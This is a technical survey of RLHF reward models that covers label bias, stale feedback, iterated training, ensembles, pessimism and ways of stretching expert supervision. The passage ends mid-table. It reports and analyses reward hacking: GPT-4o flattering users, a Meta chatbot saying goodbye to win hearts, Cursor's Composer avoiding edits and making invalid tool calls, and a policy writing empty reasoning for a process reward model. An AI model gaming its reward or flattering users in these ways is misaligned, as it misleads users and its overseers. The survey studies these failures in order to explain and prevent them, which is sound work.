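*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation between labels from systematic variation, which a model can learn. For a reward model, errors are systematic if they are related to something in the prompts or answers. If tired annotators click at random, they add noise, which averages out, but if they choose the longer answer, they teach the reward model to favour length.

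Suppose fully attentive customers would split evenly between two kinds of answer, but confident wording adds 5 percentage points to one of them. With 100 ratings, the standard error is also 5 points, so noise and bias matter about equally. The standard error falls to 0.5 points with 10,000 ratings and 0.05 points with a million, but the bias stays at 5 points. After the first few thousand ratings, the company is paying for a more precise estimate of the biased figure, 55%.

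The table sorts the problems in this way, assuming that the company goes on collecting the same kind of comparisons.

| Problem with the labels | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|
| Random slips | Average out |
| Differences that people faintly notice | Become clear, but the number of labels needed grows as 1/β² |
| Differences that nobody notices | Remain invisible |
| A shared pull towards confident, long or familiar answers | Remains, and the reward model learns it more exactly |
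| Uneven attention across pairs | Can leave the Bradley–Terry ranking wrong, though another way of fitting the data may correct it |
| Tastes that the prompt reveals | Become learnable |
| Tastes that the prompt does not reveal | Only the overall split becomes clear |
| Unequal stakes | Remain unknown unless choice frequencies follow a known rule |
| Preferences about answers that nobody compares | Remain unknown |

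Not every remaining problem is a capacity limit. If a prompt gives no clue whether a customer wants a long or a short answer, even a policy trained on true quality would have to guess. But such a policy could avoid the problems caused by unnoticed mistakes, shared biases and unequal stakes. It could give the correct refund deadline or mention the Pell Grant, while a policy trained on these comparisons may never learn to, however large its reward model is.

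## When feedback arrives faster than models are retrained

Even accurate comparisons become less useful as the policy changes. Suppose the help service collects ten million ratings a month but retrains only every three months. By then it has 30 million ratings, all of one policy's answers. It trains a reward model on them and uses it to optimise a new policy, which moves towards answers that were rare or absent in the data but that the reward model must still score. Researchers call such data stale. Collecting ratings faster doesn't solve this, because all the ratings are still of the old policy's answers.

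### Why more old ratings may not help

Suppose one in a million of the current policy's answers describes a made-up refund scheme, and the reward model overrates such answers. Optimisation can raise their share to half with a KL divergence from the current policy of about 6.2 nats, which is a small change for reinforcement learning.

The old ratings barely cover this mistake. The old policy invents a scheme in about one answer in a million, so 10,000 comparisons, with two answers each, have only a 2% chance of including one. Ten million comparisons would include about 20. Once the new policy makes the mistake half the time, about 500 of every 1,000 comparisons of its answers will pair an invented scheme with an ordinary answer. The company would need about 250 million comparisons of the old policy's answers to get 500 such pairs.

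Old ratings still help if what the reward model learns from them also applies to new mistakes. If customers have often rejected answers with invented opening hours, the reward model may also mark down answers with invented refund schemes. Relying on outdated ratings does the most harm when the new mistakes have little in common with anything in the data.

The old policy can also make the ratings it receives more useful by varying its answers. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models to sort bank customers' messages into categories. The models learned from a simulated log that recorded only whether the old policy had chosen the right category. With 5,000 log entries, the smaller model came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy it reached with full labels.

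The log was this informative partly because the old model picked categories at random in proportion to its confidence, and 10% of the time picked without regard to its confidence. Of the 2,593 wrong choices in the main log, 58% were not the model's top-ranked category, so a model that always picked its top-ranked category would never have tried them. Yuan points out that a log places no constraint on options the old model never takes. The help service could do the same by deliberately showing some customers unusual answers, though some of those answers would be bad.

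### What repeated rounds should add

Iterated RLHF tackles staleness by repeating the whole cycle: collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning law, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. They split a total distance d into k equal rounds and made two simplifying assumptions. One is that α and β stay the same in every round. The other is that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d from its starting point. Each round then gains

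(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

and all k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is β·d·log k more than a single long round would gain. The policy improves more because it moves no further than d/k before its reward model is replaced, which keeps it close to the answers that the reward model was trained on.

The table uses the same invented coefficients as the earlier example, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. Gains are in standard deviations of the reference policy's quality.

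| Rounds | Gain at 25 nats | Highest possible gain | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 55 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.96 | 220 |
| 4 | 2.78 | 5.9 | 870 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 14.8 | 5,500 |

Under the formula, the highest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which can't continue indefinitely. If quality is normally distributed, the reference policy would produce an answer 14.8 standard deviations above average only about once in 10^49 attempts. The formula also fails when a fixed distance is split into too many rounds. At 25 nats, even a perfect reward model could gain at most 7.1, but the formula exceeds that at about 290 rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, since their law breaks down over very short distances.

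Extra rounds do not reduce regressional error, the part of a high score that is due to noise. Gao and colleagues interpret this error as affecting α, which the formula leaves unchanged. If three quarters of every gain in score is noise in one long round, the same fraction is noise in ten short ones, because the new labels are as noisy as the old ones. This conclusion assumes that α stays constant, but α could rise if a developer pools the labels from all rounds, because some of the noise averages out as the data grows.

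### Four simulated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes a simulation of repeated rounds of RLHF. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

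In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats, and fell below zero. By the fourth round it stayed above zero even at high divergences, provided that each round restarted from the base policy (the one that had only imitated demonstrations). This was true of all three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

| Training data for the fourth reward model | Comparisons | Result |
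|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than the first round |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better again |
| Everything from all rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first row is the clearest evidence about staleness. Its reward model had newer comparisons than the first-round model but no more of them, and these were enough to prevent the collapse. In every round, the mismatch between the distributions of proxy and gold scores grew again once the policy had moved well past the answers in the training data. It grew fastest in the first round.

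Old comparisons were evidently still of some use, since pooling everything worked best. But pooling also quadrupled the amount of data. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the base policy's answers would have shown how much of the benefit came from quantity alone.

Rapid growth in feedback makes pooling more attractive. If the help service collects the same number of ratings in each of four rounds, only a quarter of the pool describes the latest policy. If the number grows tenfold each time, from ten thousand to ten million, the latest round makes up 90% of the pool. The company can then keep all its old ratings without letting them outweigh the new ones.

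The improvements shrank after three rounds, but this doesn't prove that quality had reached a ceiling, because Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking gains. At a fixed distance, going from one round to two adds β·d·log 2, while going from three to four adds β·d·log(4/3), about 40% as much. Larger reward models also did better throughout, so the size of the smaller ones probably limited some of the later rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design, and that is too few rounds to show whether it would eventually disappear.

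The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same way of sampling comparisons, restarting from the base policy each round produced steady progress. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy also produced steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

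The researchers attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which would also weaken the remedy. If a policy writes nearly the same answer every time, the reward model learns little from a comparison of two answers. It then gives both almost the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Restarting the policy restores the variety but discards the progress, so each round has to repeat the training from the beginning.

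In Gao and colleagues' formula, each round continues from the last, so the version that failed matches it more closely. The failure is still consistent with the formula, which predicts gains only for rounds that stop early enough. With the coefficients in the example, any round that moves the policy more than about 400 nats loses quality, and these losses add up over successive rounds. A developer who wants to continue from the previous policy therefore needs to stop each round before its peak.

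Repeated rounds of retraining are also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it, then retraining on that policy's answers, produces the same reward model. A theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

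### More prompts, lower scores

New data can fail to improve a policy even when staleness is not the problem. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from ByteDance, describes adding five million training prompts, without human labels, to an original one million. Performance did not improve, peaking at about 3,500 training steps and then declining.

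To find out why the new prompts hadn't helped, the team looked at their scores. The reward model compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. The reference was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several answers from the starting policy for other tasks. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and had exploited the reward model. Exploitation was more common and more severe at higher scores.

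To address this, the team kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, on which the policy still had something to learn and the reward model was harder to exploit. They also trained on coding and mathematics first, where unit tests or known solutions make exploitation harder. In human evaluations of a model with about 150 billion parameters, the two changes together raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6. On the team's harder automated test set, the changes added 1.4 points, including 1.1 from prompt selection.

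Performance fell, as mentioned earlier, when the team relaxed this selection to 20% or 50% of the new prompts. The team attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts. The scores suggest, more specifically, that the fall came from which prompts they added, not how many. Only about a tenth of the new prompts scored below 0.5, so a wider selection would mostly add prompts on which the policy already appeared to beat the reference, and those were where the team had found the exploitation. These scores only roughly match the selection, because the team adjusted them for differences between subjects before selecting.

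The ByteDance researchers also saw the policy's answers become less varied during training. They regard this loss of variety as a limit on RLHF that repeated rounds do not remove, which is consistent with the failure of the simulated policies to recover.

### Too much, too old or wrong

If a live service gets worse as it trains on its users' reactions, it may have too much feedback, or the feedback may be out of date or wrong. New ratings of the same kind would solve the problem if the feedback is out of date, but if it is wrong, the service needs to ask users a different question or show them more information on the screen. The service has too much feedback only if training on a random tenth of its ratings would produce a better policy than training on all of them.

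Too much feedback is the least likely of these problems, because a company can always ignore some of it. A surplus is harmful mainly if processing it delays the next retraining.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

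According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

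A signal can dominate training even if developers give it a small weight. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert concludes that the user signal overpowered the main rewards, and suspects that reinforcement learning always favours whichever objective is easiest to improve. In an invented example, the main signal counts for 90% of the reward and the thumbs signal for 10%. If two typical answers differ by 0.1 points on the main signal and by 2 points on the thumbs signal, the main signal contributes 0.09 to the difference in reward and the thumbs signal contributes 0.2. Training then favours the answer with the higher thumbs score, even if it scores lower on the main signal. The same principle underlies Razin and colleagues' result that policies learn fastest from scores that vary widely.

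Old feedback can't be the main explanation for the GPT-4o failure. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who reacted positively to its answers, so the company had current feedback. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users seemed to like the model. The feedback was the wrong kind, because a thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time, and collecting more of them would only have measured that more precisely.

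### Learning from hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a more controlled test of live feedback at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict which messages would get one, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in how much weight training gave this prediction. All three also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

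| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in message after message, most often when the user's prompt gave no clear instruction. Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this correlation, so the policy learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained for hearts also ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often.

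Meta's feedback was sparse. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 100,000 hearts in the training data would represent about 100 million messages if each heart appeared once. Feedback was also sparse in the live test, so even with a million prompts per version, the 95% interval for the 9.7% increase ran from 0.7% to 18.7%.

The reward model's age was probably not the main problem either. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. When the team optimised for its predictions, real users gave more hearts, so the reward model remained useful even after the policy had changed. In experiments with gold models, overoptimisation makes the policy worse by the same standard that produced the labels. Here the policy improved by that standard, users' hearts, but it was too narrow.

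Here too, the model was trained on the wrong feedback. Every message without a heart was a negative example in the training data, although most users who are satisfied with an answer never react to it. Hearts also cluster in emotional conversations, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to stay active, but this correlation can't show that getting more hearts makes a chatbot more useful.

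The size of the harm is less certain. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements, not from the users in the live test. Part of the decline may also have occurred because optimising for hearts left less training effort for helpfulness. Even so, the team concluded that tricks like the goodbyes "put a hard limit on how far we optimize" for hearts. Collecting more hearts would not lift that limit, because they would confirm that people like friendly goodbyes, but data that separated friendly endings from useful answers might lift it.

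### Retraining every five hours

Frequent retraining can nearly eliminate old feedback, as the coding-tool company Cursor showed in 2026 by retraining its Composer model every five hours. In a live test, Jackson and colleagues found that users kept 2.28% more of the new version's edits in their code, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and got answers 10.3% faster.

Cursor's experience counts against the first premise of the argument for a capacity limit, that feedback grows faster than a model can integrate it. High volume may even help a pipeline keep up. Jackson and colleagues report that users' reactions are a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch even when the data are fresh. A busy service collects such a batch sooner than a quiet one, so it can retrain more often.

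Fresh data did not stop Cursor's Composer model from exploiting its reward. Besides making invalid tool calls to avoid negative rewards, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of answers with edits would have fallen steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. The feedback was only hours old, so the problem was how Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards. Frequent retraining did let the engineers see and correct the problem quickly.

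Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to exploit its reward, because real users trying to finish their work are less likely than a simulated test to reward such behaviour. They acknowledge that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. It may also depend on the task. A programmer soon finds out whether code works, but someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice may never learn that the answer was bad. Many users in OpenAI's test liked a version that flattered them.

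Longer tasks will make fresh feedback harder to get. Composer's users currently react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone checks the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. It will also be older. If a user returns after ten hours and Cursor still releases a version every five hours, the feedback will apply to a model two versions out of date.

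## Making a reward model harder to exploit

Even when a company collects fresh feedback, it often can't change what its users tell it, but it can change how it turns their comparisons into scores or how much it trusts those scores. The answer to the capacity question depends partly on whether such methods raise the peak of true quality or only postpone the decline.

### Several reward models instead of one

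If the help service trains one reward model, the policy can score well by exploiting that model's mistakes. The company can instead train an ensemble of reward models on the same ratings and combine their scores. It can take the mean, take the lowest score (worst-case scoring), or penalise disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the variance between the models' scores from the mean. The table shows three invented answers, with a penalty of half the variance.

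| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund deadline | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Invented refund scheme | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Padded list, no deadline | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Only Model 1 scores the invented scheme too highly, but that score is high enough to lift the scheme's mean above the correct answer's. The two cautious rules rank the scheme last. All three models score the padded list too highly, so it ranks first under every rule.

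Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The five members of each ensemble differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layer and the order of their training data. In some runs the team deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

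With best-of-n sampling at n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models achieved up to about 30% more gold reward than single models did on average, and up to about 75% more with noisy labels. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring still needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

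These results came from one gold model's labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached less optimistic conclusions. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They also added a small penalty that pulled the scores towards a common zero point, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix one, and without it the lowest of several scores is meaningless.

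The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often, and tended to overrate the answers that the others scored highest.

In best-of-n sampling on summaries, answers chosen by ensembles of reward models with different pretraining won 90% of comparisons with the reference policy, against 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. A likely reason is that the training comparisons only determine how a reward model scores answers like those in the dataset. Its scores for unfamiliar answers depend more on features from pretraining, which copies of the same pretrained model share.

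Pretraining the members of an ensemble differently did not remove errors that they all shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against such an ensemble, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

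Later work puts a number on the loss from shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that averaging J reward models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would, where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number is worth more than two.

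In the earlier example, the error has three times the variance of quality. With one reward model, the highest-scoring of 100 answers is 1.25 standard deviations better than average. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors raises this to 1.98. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is only 1.50, and even an unlimited number of such models would give only 1.59.

Disagreement between the models can't reveal the part of the error they share. Suppose padded lists are one point worse than the company thinks, and every model overrates them by one point more. The scores would be the same as before, so the company couldn't use them to tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires either an outside signal of quality, such as the audits described earlier, or further assumptions.

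Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for the policy. As an ensemble grows, the quality of the ideal policy under a KL penalty approaches what the members' long-run average score would produce. The resulting policy is as good as one trained on true quality if that average is correct, but it inherits any bias the members share. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members, multiplied by a constant that depends on the penalty strength. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant's worst-case value is about 7 when the penalty strength is 1 and about 5 billion when it is 0.1. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating how many models a developer needs when the penalty is weak.

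An ensemble of reward models reduces only errors that differ between training runs, so it doesn't correct mistakes in the labels, which affect every member. Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less compute because the members share a common core and differ only in small added parts, though sharing more of the model probably makes their errors more alike.

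### Caution about unfamiliar answers

Pessimism means treating an uncertain score as a low one. Worst-case scoring is pessimistic and uses disagreement as the sign of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues, who analysed how best-of-n depends on the reward model's error, instead treat a score as uncertain when the reference policy rarely gives that answer. A reward model can have a small average error on the reference policy's answers and still be badly wrong about the rare ones.

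Best-of-n has no separate control for this risk, because n also sets how many good answers it finds. The earlier bound let the loss from overoptimisation grow with ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error, and Huang and colleagues prove that losses of about this size do occur in some cases. Their alternative aims for a fixed policy,

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where r is the proxy reward, β sets the strength of the caution, and c is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score.

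The method first draws n answers to estimate c. It then goes through a batch of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to the factor in the formula, and returns the first one it accepts. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no answer can become more than roughly R/β times as likely as before. Drawing more answers brings the method closer to its target policy but doesn't change that policy.

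In the earlier three-answer example, the rare bad answers have the highest score, and the average quality of best-of-n peaked at 0.84. The table gives the results of the pessimistic policy with unlimited draws.

| Caution β | Good | Fair | Bad | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 42% | 2% | 0.76 |
| 0.07 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 0.69 |
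| 0.0004 or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Pessimism with a suitable β does better here than best-of-n at any n, but overoptimisation returns if β is too small. The ideal policy under a KL penalty also reaches 0.86 at its best setting, so much of the benefit comes from controlling restraint separately from the number of draws. One practical advantage of pessimism is that it can take less computation, because sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can require a number of draws that grows exponentially with R/β.

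The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning that the reference policy must already give good answers reasonably often. With the best β, the shortfall from a better target policy is at most about ε√C, where C measures how rarely the reference policy gives the target's answers. Suppose the target always gives one particular answer and the error ε is 0.01. If the reference policy gives that answer one time in 100, C is 100 and the shortfall is at most about 0.1. If the reference policy gives it one time in a million, the bound rises to about 10, which guarantees nothing when quality lies between 0 and 1.

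Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and reads their scores can improve on ε√C by more than a constant factor. Pessimism therefore changes how the policy is optimised but doesn't reduce the reward model's error. The best β depends on ε and C, which the developer usually doesn't know, so someone has to tune β against true quality.

The team compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 8,192 samples from the small model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the reference policy, each with a margin of about 1.

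| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented a loss but produced almost no gain. Switching to a better reward model helped far more than changing the method. The comparison is also biased towards pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but not the best n. With good reward models, the two methods performed about equally well, which fits the theory that a well-chosen n should already be close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

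### Subtracting known biases

Some reward model errors are well known, such as overrating length, bold type or lists. *CoLD* (2025), a method for scoring steps in mathematical reasoning, estimates how much of a score comes from length alone and subtracts it. If length accounts for 1.2 of the padded list's 2.0 points, its corrected score is 0.8, which is lower than the short, correct answer's 1.1. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes an earlier method, ODIN, which trains a reward model to score quality and length separately, then uses only the quality score to train the policy.

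*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests the idea on formatting, using training data biased towards it. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The paper's method and an older method, Format Decoupling, both brought these figures close to 50%. Deleting the biased examples reduced the bias only partly. It also made the reward model much worse on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, evidently because the deleted examples contained information about quality too.

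These methods can correct biases in human judgement as well as errors in the reward model. If customers favour confident or long answers, the scores of a reward model that ignores confidence or length will be closer to true quality than the customers' ratings are. However, the developer needs information from outside the ratings to decide that a cue is false.

The developer also has to know which cues to look for. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold type. Meta's developers would not have put "bye" on such a list before their chatbot began saying goodbye to get heart reactions from users. A familiar cue can also have the opposite effect in a new task. In the mathematics tests in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary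 reward models gave longer answers lower scores.

### Reading the policy's internal states

A reward model normally sees only the text of an answer, and it stays fixed while the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which lets the reward model change along with the policy. R2M also feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the text. A small added module picks out the useful parts of these states, and its influence grows during training.

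After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each prompt and treats the higher-scored one as preferred. It then trains the added module and the scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra loss term that widens the gaps between scores. The rest of the reward model stays frozen. Unlike retraining in rounds, this needs little computation and no new human labels.

The main tests used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a policy's answers with those of another model. A Llama-3 policy with 8 billion parameters, trained with the reinforcement learning method RLOO, won 30.2% of comparisons with the frozen reward model and 38.2% with R2M. Answers were slightly shorter with R2M, so length does not explain the gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

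This is surprising, because R2M learns from its own scores. If it overrates invented refund schemes, it will label them as preferred and then be trained on those labels, which reinforces the error. Any new information has to come from the policy's hidden states. The controls support this explanation. Updating only the scoring layer on its own labels, without hidden states, gave a win rate of 31.8%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%. The policy may represent facts about its answers that the reward model would not infer from the text.

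Some of the improvement may come from faster learning. Razin and colleagues showed that policies learn faster when scores differ more. Removing the term that widens the gaps between scores lowered R2M's win rate to 36.2%. Huang, Xia and colleagues also found that the policy moved further from its starting point under R2M and still did better, which they take as a sign that R2M resists exploitation. But they do not plot an independent measure of quality against KL divergence, so we can only infer that quality peaks higher under R2M.

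R2M changes both the reward model and the pipeline, since the scores adjust as the policy changes. Its main risk, described in Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, is that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. New human labels could correct these blind spots, but R2M does not collect any.

### High scores for empty reasoning

A developer might hope to prevent exploitation by using a process reward model, which scores every step of a chain of reasoning instead of the answer as a whole. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two such models, with no other reward, on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students.

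Under the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3–4%. Under the second, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The Qwen reward applied worst-case scoring to the steps of an answer, using the lowest step score as the reward. A single mistake therefore lowers the reward, so the safest answer makes no mathematical claim.

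Both types of reward model had looked robust in some earlier tests on ordinary solutions, where rewording changed the scores of 7-billion-parameter versions by less than 0.1 in most cases. But when Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from the policy trained against the Skywork model, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had scored 0.25, so 43% of the gain came from style. A reward model can therefore pass a test for false cues on ordinary answers and still reward those cues in optimised ones.

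Attacking the reward models directly was also a poor guide to how well they would withstand training. The team searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the search failed against the Qwen model, the one that ordinary training then exploited completely.

The policy in this experiment could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from and could exploit the reward much more easily than it could improve. The result may not hold for problems that a policy can sometimes solve. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen model, whose score fell by 0.85 on average when the team changed the numbers in a question but left the solution unchanged.

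### Higher peaks or later declines

Showing that a method raises the peak requires comparing the best results with and without it, over all amounts of optimisation. Most of these experiments compare results at only one stopping point. Coste and colleagues measured their largest gains at n = 12,500, where performance with a single reward model may already have been falling. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 draws, although by then accuracy under best-of-n with the weakest reward model had risen and then fallen.

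Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training policies with reinforcement learning at several strengths of the KL penalty. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining gave a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than single models did, and quality declined only with the smallest members. This suggests that such ensembles raise peak quality as well as delay its decline. However, the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, and evaluation with a separate judge, PaLM 2, showed more overoptimisation.

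There are also theoretical reasons to expect a higher peak. In the Gaussian example, quality doesn't decline as n grows, and averaging out independent errors still improves the chosen answer at every n. With pessimism, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to the error ε, while best-of-n can fall short by as much as ε^(2/3) even at its best n. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.01 and about 0.05.

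None of the methods can reliably supply what the ratings leave out. In the earlier example of a reward model that recognises clear answers but ignores refund deadlines, quality could not exceed 0.75. If customers don't know the deadline, every member of an ensemble trained on their ratings will ignore it too. Pessimism only limits how strongly the policy favours clear answers, and there is no false cue to subtract. The policy's hidden states might reflect whether it has learned the deadline, but R2M would start from scores that depend only on clarity, so its training pairs would not teach it to use that information.

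## Getting more supervision from each human judgement

The help service's refund specialists know about the deadline, which customers' ratings don't reflect. But if each comparison took a specialist one minute, ten million comparisons a month would keep about a thousand specialists busy full time. The company needs each expert judgement to guide much more training than a single comparison can. Most methods for this use an AI model or a program to do part of the judging, which may only shift the limit to the new judge.

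### Millions of labels from a small human-checked set

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly small number of human judgements to clean up a public pool of 40 million pairs of answers with existing labels, many of them written by language models. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million extra unchecked pairs did not improve the initial reward model.

Fewer than 20 annotators checked part of the pool. They could search the web, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team reports fewer than 500,000 fully checked pairs, but its reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week over nine months suggests about 100,000.

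The team then repeated three steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and test it on the human-checked pairs.
2. Search the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those in the test. The search returns eight if the reward model got the test pair wrong, and fewer if it got the pair right with confidence.
3. Ask several language models to label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples, and combine their votes.

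Each mistake that a human label exposes therefore produces up to eight new labels in the same area. After these rounds the team had about a million pairs, and it processed the rest of the pool automatically. One filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained purely on human-checked data, and with either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. The final training set had 26 million pairs. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and 92% of those the filters had reversed.

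| Reward model | Parameters | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8 |
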